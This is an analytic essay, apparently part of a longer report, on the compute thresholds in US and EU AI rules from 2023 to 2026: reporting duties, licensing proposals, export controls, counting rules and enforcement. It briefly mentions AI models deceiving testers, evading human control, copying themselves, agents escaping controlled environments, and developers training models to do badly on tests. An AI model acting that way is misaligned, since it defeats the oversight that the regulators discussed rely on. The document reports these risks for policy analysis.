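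Besides the order's three subjects, the bureau's questions would cover "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, as well as activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The proposal presents this addition as a requirement of the order, but the order's own list ends with red-teaming. The addition was broad enough that officials could have asked about internal use, or about signs that a model was deceiving its testers, without a new statute or even a new rule.

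Commerce gave four reasons for needing the information. The defence industry had to have access to the best models to compete with foreign rivals. The models had to be reliable, because a military product that behaved unpredictably could injure or kill people. They had to withstand attackers who might disable or manipulate them. Finally, the country had to prepare for foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use the models to develop weapons. Only this last reason concerns misuse. The other three would apply to any important military supplier, as Commerce was relying on a law about industrial preparedness and argued on those terms.

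*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) is the department's press release for the same rule. Its examples of dangerous capabilities are assistance with cyberattacks and help for non-experts seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also mentions misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors. It leaves out self-replication and the evasion of human control, although both are in the rule, so anyone who read only the press release would not have known that the government was asking about loss of control.

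The press release's choice of examples doesn't amount to concealment. A press release has room for only a couple, and a press officer would probably pick the ones that readers already understand. Commerce also published the full proposed rule, with the order's definition of dangerous models, and asked for public comment. Its officials said openly that they wanted to learn what the most advanced models could do. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the proposal, said the department was developing "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research".

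The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce never issued a final version. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (AGORA, 2024), as neither enacted nor finalised.

### The senators who wanted licences

In April 2024, while Commerce was still working from its first survey, four senators proposed going much further. They were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Their plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear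 development. They took the threshold from Biden's order, calling it "the standard identified by Executive Order 14110", and wanted it reviewed regularly.

They proposed controls at three stages. Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing hardware would report big transactions and check who their customers were. Developers would notify an oversight body before training began, build in safeguards, and protect the model from leaks and theft. Before release, the body would evaluate the model and decide whether to license it. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

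The senators left open who would do this, suggesting a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department with its national laboratories, or a new agency. The chosen body would employ AI scientists and engineers as well as specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. This was the most institutionally ambitious federal plan built on the 10^26 threshold. It would have created the kind of expert body that Whittlestone and Clark had wanted and given it legal powers they had not asked for.

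All of these powers were directed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, quotes Romney as wanting to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI to cause widespread harm". The framework explicitly limited the evaluation before release to whether the model had sufficient safeguards against these four threats. If examiners had found that a model with excellent safeguards against terrorists also lied to its operators, they would have had no ground to refuse a licence unless they could connect the deception to one of the four threats.

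Here the misuse argument clearly narrowed a legal power. Biden's order named evasion of human control as a risk but gave officials no power to act on it. The senators' proposal would have let an oversight body block a model's release, but not on the grounds that the model could evade human control. The body would also have studied new risks and reported them to Congress, which might have remedied the omission. But it would have had to ask Congress for a wider mandate, perhaps after finding a model it had no authority to refuse.

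The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long worked on the problem of controlling advanced AI, commended the senators for addressing extreme risks. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (MIRI, 2024), it asked them to cover the difficulty of controlling increasingly capable autonomous systems as well as misuse, and warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. MIRI made this argument openly during the comment period the senators had set, so at least one group that feared loss of control did not use bioweapons to disguise that concern.

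Romney had called the framework a starting point for discussion, and Congress did not enact it, so it can't show whether the misuse argument was strong enough to get a licensing law passed. Two Republicans endorsed mandatory licences for AI models, which suggests that the argument had some appeal across party lines. But the plan covered only models that the senators described as "still yet to be developed", and a requirement is easier to support when it applies to no existing product.

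### The end of the reporting duties

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which also revoked a number of Biden's other orders. An executive order was enough to end the thresholds because they had never been put into a statute or a final regulation.

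The revocation ended the order's instructions that Commerce collect reports on large models and clusters and propose reporting on foreign cloud customers. It also ended the interim triggers, including the biological one. The proposed quarterly reporting rule no longer had a policy to carry out. Because the rule was only a proposal, no company had ever owed a quarterly report. The January 2024 survey is the only collection of reports that Commerce publicly described.

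The Defense Production Act was unchanged, so the government could still demand information from AI companies. A later president could order another survey without going to Congress, and Commerce kept whatever it had learned from the first one, along with its AI testing institute, which survived under a new name. But the government no longer received regular reports. Because the compute threshold was set above existing models, those reports would have become more valuable as more companies crossed it. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models asked companies to submit them for review voluntarily.

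### The control on model weights

A week before the revocation, the Biden administration had used the same number in a much stronger rule. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which Commerce brought into effect on 13 January 2025, mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. It also introduced a control on the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

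Exporting such weights to any destination would require a licence if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*, officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in countries the government considered low-risk could use an exception if they met specific security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the threshold as adjustable.

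For the first time, a developer whose model crossed 10^26 operations would have needed a licence, but the licence governed only where the weights could go. A developer could still train a model of any size in the United States and use it there without a licence, however badly the model behaved. The licence requirement addressed one route to misuse, in which a hostile government or group obtains the weights. It helped against loss of control only indirectly, through security conditions that might also stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

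The control did not cover published weights, which makes practical sense because a licence can't keep weights from foreigners once anyone can download them. But this meant the rule covered the models that were hardest for a terrorist to get and left out the easiest. A developer that found the licensing rules too burdensome could also have avoided them by publishing its weights.

The export rule remained in place after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because Commerce had issued it under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it and would rescind it.

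The rule remained in law after this announcement, although many accounts treat the announcement as its end. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026) that Commerce had adopted a blanket policy of not enforcing the rule, while the rule, including its control on model weights, remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came only on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rescission removed the classification for model weights.

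For a year and a half, US regulations contained a compute threshold for model weights that no company had to obey. Commerce wrote in the rescission that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Commerce took eighteen months to remove the text, but it had stopped the rule's effect with a press release. The episode provides little evidence about whether licensing by compute would have worked, but it shows that putting a threshold into a regulation protects it less than one might expect.

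The rule that replaced it requires licences for exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed Meta achieved with its chips, 750 of them would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new limit therefore covers customers with far too little computing power to train a model above the old threshold, and it applies whatever they use the chips for.

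## The 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

President Trump ended the first American threshold by revoking the executive order that set it. The European threshold is part of a statute, the AI Act, so repealing it would take new legislation, although the European Commission can change the number on its own initiative. The European duties are also heavier. The American order required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report to the government, whereas a developer who offers a model above 10^25 operations in the EU must also assess and reduce the dangers it poses.

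### A presumption, not a definition

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

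The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the official text as amended to 27 July 2026. Under that text, officials should evaluate a model's capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks, but they must presume it has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111, an explanatory passage before the articles, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do (quoted from the copy in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*).

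High-impact capability is therefore relative to the best models of the day. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state explicitly that it does not refer to a fixed level and that the Commission expects it to change. Biden's order instead defined the models it covered by their performance at dangerous tasks. Some of Anderljung's coauthors had wanted a definition that did not require anyone to judge a model's dangers first, and the European test comes close to that, because the duties apply without anyone having to show that a model could help a terrorist.

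A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, report it to two significant digits and explain how they calculated it. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 has to keep checking the total during training and afterwards.

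The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, it must show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks despite meeting the requirement. The guidelines suggest evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the developer deals with them.

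The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 in the strict class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, it must apply criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's test results and how widely people use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The interim triggers in the American order had no comparable procedure for an individual model that was dangerous but trained with little compute.

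### The duties, and the dangers behind them

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rough guide, if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The American threshold for biological models is also 10^23, but the Commission's figure is unrelated to biology.

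The developer of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

Developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. The Act doesn't require a licence to train or release a model, so in that respect it is weaker than the four American senators' plan. But its duties cover much more than biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, the only ones the senators would have let examiners consider.

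*Recital 110*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says systemic risks include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It lists misuse among the conditions that influence these risks, along with the model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools. It later mentions intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, as the Bletchley Declaration had, as well as models that copy themselves.

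The Commission later gave a shorter list of the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, followed by loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. The first four are also the specific risks named in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

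The Commission lists weapons first, as the American order did. It lists loss of control second, as a danger in itself, whereas the American order included only the evasion of oversight by deception. Misuse was therefore a smaller part of the European case for the threshold than of the American one. The laws behind the two thresholds probably explain much of this difference. Biden relied on a statute about national defence, while the AI Act was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights across the European market.

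### How the negotiators arrived at 10^25

Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text of the Act on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents. Biden had signed his order 40 days earlier, so they could have copied its threshold of 10^26, but they chose one ten times lower.

The public record shows what the threshold was for but not how the negotiators calculated it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the threshold was meant "to capture the most advanced models", which came from a handful of companies. The external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre concludes that the negotiators "likely" chose 10^25 to match the best models at the time of drafting. Outside experts wrote the study in 2025, so this is an informed guess.

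If they are right, the European negotiators had a different aim from the Americans, who set their threshold above all or virtually all models in use. A threshold set at the level of the best existing models soon covers products already on sale. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 by February 2025: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was also above it. A European official worried about criminal use of the models of 2024 therefore had a law that applied to several of them, at least on paper.

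The Commission's questions and answers cite an Epoch AI estimate that a training run at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros. This is well above Heim and Koessler's rough figure of $7 million, which covered only chip rental for the final run.

### Which operations count

The Act requires developers to count computation from all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". In its 2025 guidelines the Commission explained how it would apply this phrase. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission said it would base its enforcement on them.

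| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that outsiders can't access | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that anyone can access | No |
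| Testing the model, including red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers during training | No |

If a developer generates 100 artificial samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. Each operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

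The exclusion for imitation could matter a great deal because developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model can become far more capable than its own training compute would lead one to expect. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, keeps it private, and sells a distilled version trained with 5 × 10^24. The large model's training would not count towards the distilled version's total, which would stay below the threshold.

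Another part of the guidelines may close this loophole. It treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. On that reading, the small model would be a later version of the large one. The guidelines do not reconcile this broad idea of a model with the exclusion in the counting rules. The Commission could avoid the question by designating the small model on the basis of its capabilities.

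The guidelines also settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. A company generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25. The Commission reasons that the compute needed for a given modification grows roughly with the size of the model, so a fractional threshold works similarly for large and small models.

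A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Someone could therefore train Llama further with 10^25 operations without taking on the duties, although a company that trained a new model with slightly more than that would have to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's compute and said the rule was mainly for the future.

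The one-third rule does little against misuse, because someone could probably strip the safeguards from an open model or teach it about pathogens with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and so wouldn't take on the duties. The Commission's reason for holding those who make large modifications responsible is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee small modifications, including malicious ones, and consider them before publishing the weights.

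### Ten times higher?

In the Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could not examine them all thoroughly. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

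The study cites Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half. If the trend had continued, the largest training runs in December 2026 would have exceeded a threshold set at the level of the largest runs in December 2023 by a factor of about 60 to 125.

Erben and colleagues suggested two ways to keep the threshold up to date. The law could tie it to the size of the largest training runs, for instance at a tenth of the largest known run. Or officials could review it twice a year, considering how many models it covered, how much new models had improved, and how quickly training was becoming more efficient. The two approaches could be combined, since a review could correct a formula that had begun to give poor results.

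They also explained why an update might raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it are that people may learn to defend themselves against an ability that was once dangerous, and that regulators can examine only a limited number of models. They asked whether the aim is to learn what the newest models can do or to cover every model with a certain level of capability.

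Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends partly on which danger the regulator fears most. A criminal can do as much damage with a given model after better ones appear, unless defences have improved. A regulator who is mainly worried about misuse therefore has a reason to keep older models under the rules and to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the main worry is an unfamiliar system that its developer can't control, it makes more sense to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow and spend scarce expertise on the newest models. The Act's definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the threshold.

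France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported their pressure in July 2025 in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex. Mistral was one company that stood to gain, since Epoch AI had put its Large 2 model above 10^25. Experts worried about advanced AI also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the US Senate about AI two years earlier.

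Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a kind of secondary legislation. Officials told Bertuzzi's publication that they preferred not to link the change to a wider simplification of EU digital law. They planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025.

By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable for companies. In July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the threshold in the consolidated text is still 10^25.

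Even if the threshold stays at 10^25, a model above it can escape the strict rules if the Commission accepts its developer's rebuttal. The Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification and how far its training compute exceeds the threshold, so the developer of a modest model just above 10^25 might well succeed in 2026. But each case takes work from both the company and the AI Office, whose projected staffing already looks inadequate according to a report by the organisation Pour Demain cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A single change to the threshold would spare them many of these decisions.

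Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also have drawbacks. Llama 3.1 would no longer fall under the presumption, even though anyone with enough computing power can run it without supervision. The Commission could keep such models under the strict rules by designating them, but it would have to justify each designation, whereas at present the developer has to argue for an exemption.

### Enforcement begins

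The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year it relied on notifications and on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office presses developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, the Commission said these dialogues would remain its first choice and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It would use formal powers, such as demanding access to a model or ordering its withdrawal, if the dialogues were not enough.

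The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions.

In the first set, on safety and security, the AI Office asked how developers protected their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent experts evaluated the models, and how the companies monitored them after release. The questions about AI-related threats are relevant to loss of control as well as theft. The second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined the informal dialogues.

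Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, instead says that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The report may have combined the two sets. Every developer of a general-purpose model has copyright duties, regardless of training compute, so a request to 30 companies about their training data is little evidence of whether the 10^25 threshold is working.

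The Commission did not name the companies it had contacted. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Those companies may therefore have already answered the questions. Receiving a request did not mean that a company had broken the law. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

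The AI Office also opened a secure channel for employees to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Erben and colleagues had recommended such a channel because officials would otherwise struggle to discover a training run that a company hadn't declared. They had also suggested obtaining usage data from cloud companies, but thought it unclear whether the Act authorized the Commission to do so.

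Outsiders can't easily tell which models are subject to the strict rules. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. Independent estimates show which models have probably crossed the threshold, but not which developers have notified the Commission or successfully contested the presumption.

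Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension applies to all three models that LexisNexis listed. Under the guidelines, it covers such a model throughout its life, and the developer's later improvements count as part of the same model, so a new version built on an old training run may also benefit. For the first year of enforcement, the Commission's powers are therefore strongest over new models, and some of the models that led to complaints about the threshold in 2025 don't yet have to comply fully.

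### Models that stay inside the company

The Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, for example by offering it through an app, a cloud service or a download. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and uses it only to help its own researchers, crossing the threshold may have no legal effect.

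The Commission counts internal use as putting a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This probably covers a model that runs part of a service for European customers, but probably not one that only designs experiments for its own successor, even though a system nobody could control might do great harm in that kind of work.

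Recital 97 makes the position less clear. As the Commission's questions and answers discuss, it exempts models used for purely internal, harmless processes, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. One could read this as covering even a model that never leaves the company. But recitals only help to interpret the articles, and the articles place the duties on a provider, defined as someone who puts a model on the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

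The Commission considers a model's life to start with its main training run, and expects a developer that intends to sell the model in Europe to assess and reduce its risks continuously from then on. In October 2026, Virkkunen said that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, had been less reassuring in September, after AI agents escaped from controlled environments. He argued that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so it might not cover an accident during a test. Virkkunen's claim is most convincing for a model that is already on the market or clearly on its way there. Huijts is probably right about a model whose developer has not decided to release it, or has decided to release it only outside Europe, because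 the Commission would struggle to show that anyone was its provider.

The misuse argument explains little of this gap. The Act lists loss of control among the dangers, and the Commission kept it near the top of its list. The Act takes the concept of "placing on the market" from EU product law, and the guidelines refer readers to the Commission's general handbook on product rules to interpret it. That law protects people from goods that someone supplies to them, and a model that only its developer uses is not supplied to anyone.

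## Whether training compute still tracks danger, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is reasonable only while models trained with more compute are also more capable. Researchers were already arguing about that link in mid-2024, when President Biden's order was in force and the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. Since then, developers have found several ways to make a model more capable without a larger training run.

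### The dispute of 2024

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, with tests used to determine which safeguards a model needs. Because compute is crude evidence of risk, they want the duties it triggers to be light, or at least reversible, so that the developer of a harmless model can drop its precautions. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, although a large audience isn't evidence of harm.

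*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents many of her arguments to policymakers. Both sides had a stake in the debate. Cohere might have to comply with rules on AI models, and Heim and Koessler worked at GovAI, which had recommended a reporting threshold to the White House in 2023.

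Hooker points out that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. She thinks officials should first name the risks they have in mind, so that scientists can check whether the threshold is in the right place. Heim and Koessler answer that regulators impose duties on frontier models as a precaution, because the models might be dangerous. They would set the threshold according to where the frontier is, which they put at 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 2024. The European threshold therefore covered models at the frontier, and the American one only models beyond it. This gives a reason for the rough size of each number but doesn't identify a danger that begins there, so Hooker's objection still holds against anyone who defends 10^26 by pointing to bioweapons.

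Small models also often beat much larger ones. In Hooker's examples, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent within two years.

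However, these comparisons count parameters, whereas the legal thresholds count operations. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. In both of Hooker's pairs, the smaller model is also the newer one, so her examples show that methods improve from year to year. They give little evidence on whether a small training run can match the largest runs of the same year, which is what matters to defenders of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes win, but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so help with bioweapons would probably appear in them first.

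Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. She argues that scaling laws predict loss, but performance on real tasks is often erratic. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have not. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, because every data point requires another training run. If she is right, nobody can say how much compute it takes before a model can help build a weapon. Heim and Koessler conclude from the same uncertainty that models larger than any before them are the ones to test, because they are the most likely to have abilities that nobody foresaw. This is a good argument for testing the largest models, though it doesn't justify exempting the rest.

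Even a reliable measure of capability would not measure risk. Cohere compares judging AI by compute to judging electricity by wattage, when the same wattage might run a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that summarises hospital notes can do harm that the same model could not do in a historical archive. Two models trained with equal compute may also differ in risk because only one developer trained its model to behave safely. Heim and Koessler accept most of this and think most AI law should ignore compute. They would base rules on hiring or education on how people use a model, and apply copyright and privacy rules to models of every size. Differences in safety training matter less for misuse, because users find ways around refusals and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

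Developers might also game compute thresholds. Hooker notes that a company could avoid the American biological threshold of 10^23 operations by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, could handle such sequences though it was trained mainly on other data. Heim and Koessler reply that compute is generally hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer could more easily train a model to do badly on a particular test.

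A compute threshold can serve as a first filter that decides which models must be tested. The tests should then reveal if a model above the threshold is harmless, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that stays below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and leave them partly to other laws. How serious this gap is depends on what a government wants to find with the threshold.

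### The frontier and the tools of misuse

Erben and colleagues distinguished two aims for a threshold: learning what the newest models can do, and covering every model with a certain level of capability. The first aim requires finding the models at the frontier, which is also where loss of control is mainly a concern, at least at first. For a government worried about misuse, the second requires finding every model that would substantially help someone attack a network or make a pathogen. In 2023 one threshold could plausibly serve both aims, because any model able to give such help would probably be among the largest. Over time, more of the dangerous models fall behind the frontier, as newer models overtake them and other developers learn to match them more cheaply.

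Compute worked poorly as a measure for the biological threshold, which was the clearest attempt to find tools of misuse. By mid-2024, according to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times the threshold of 10^23 operations, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. They did not appear to pose a markedly different risk from earlier models. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Data quality matters much more for specialised biological tools than for general models, and researchers have published little on how such tools scale. The tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to cover them would cover many laboratories.

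### More capability from less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves when researchers remove duplicate documents from the training data, so the model doesn't train on the same text twice, or when they design models that learn more from each token.

Suppose efficiency triples every year. This is a cautious assumption beside the tenfold median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which its own authors distrust. After three years, a developer needs only a twenty-seventh of the original compute:

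10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, less than half the European threshold. It would have dropped below that threshold after just over two years. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a year, the figure for 2026 would be 10^23, the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

The cost falls even faster. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, the 2026 training run would cost $2.6 million instead of $70 million. They also cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost to about $1 million. Cheaper operations let more people afford a model but don't change what a given number of operations can achieve, so only the improvement in efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold.

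Sastry and colleagues, who favoured governing AI through compute, warned in February 2024 that progress in hardware and software would weaken many such measures. Heim and Koessler expected the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. But adjusting a threshold in either direction creates problems. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the American policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that regulators will have to raise a threshold to spare start-ups as compute gets cheaper, but that small models will soon match the large ones the threshold used to cover.

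DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the problem in practice. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent language models, reports that it was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The hardware figures are consistent with this amount of compute. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million in all. To reach that amount of compute, each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations per second, somewhat fewer than the 400 trillion Meta achieved with similar chips.

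Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold, but most of those operations never took place. Hooker had recommended that regulators count every expert in such a model, not only the active ones. For a model whose experts train together, the 3.3 × 10^24 figure already includes the training of every expert, since different tokens pass through different experts.

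Before post-training, V3 did much better than Llama 3.1 405B on multilingual, coding and mathematics tests run by DeepSeek itself, although Llama had used more than eleven times as much compute. A high score in mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous. Still, the AI Act presumes that Llama has high-impact capabilities but doesn't presume this of V3, which came out only five months later. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on V3, would also fall below the Act's threshold, since the estimate of 20 percent for its post-training would bring the total to only about 4 × 10^24.

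Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and danger. A small "student" model learns from solutions that a large "teacher" model writes out, or from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. Both are more informative than ordinary web text, so the student needs less compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student nearly as capable as its teacher but trained with less than 10^25 operations.

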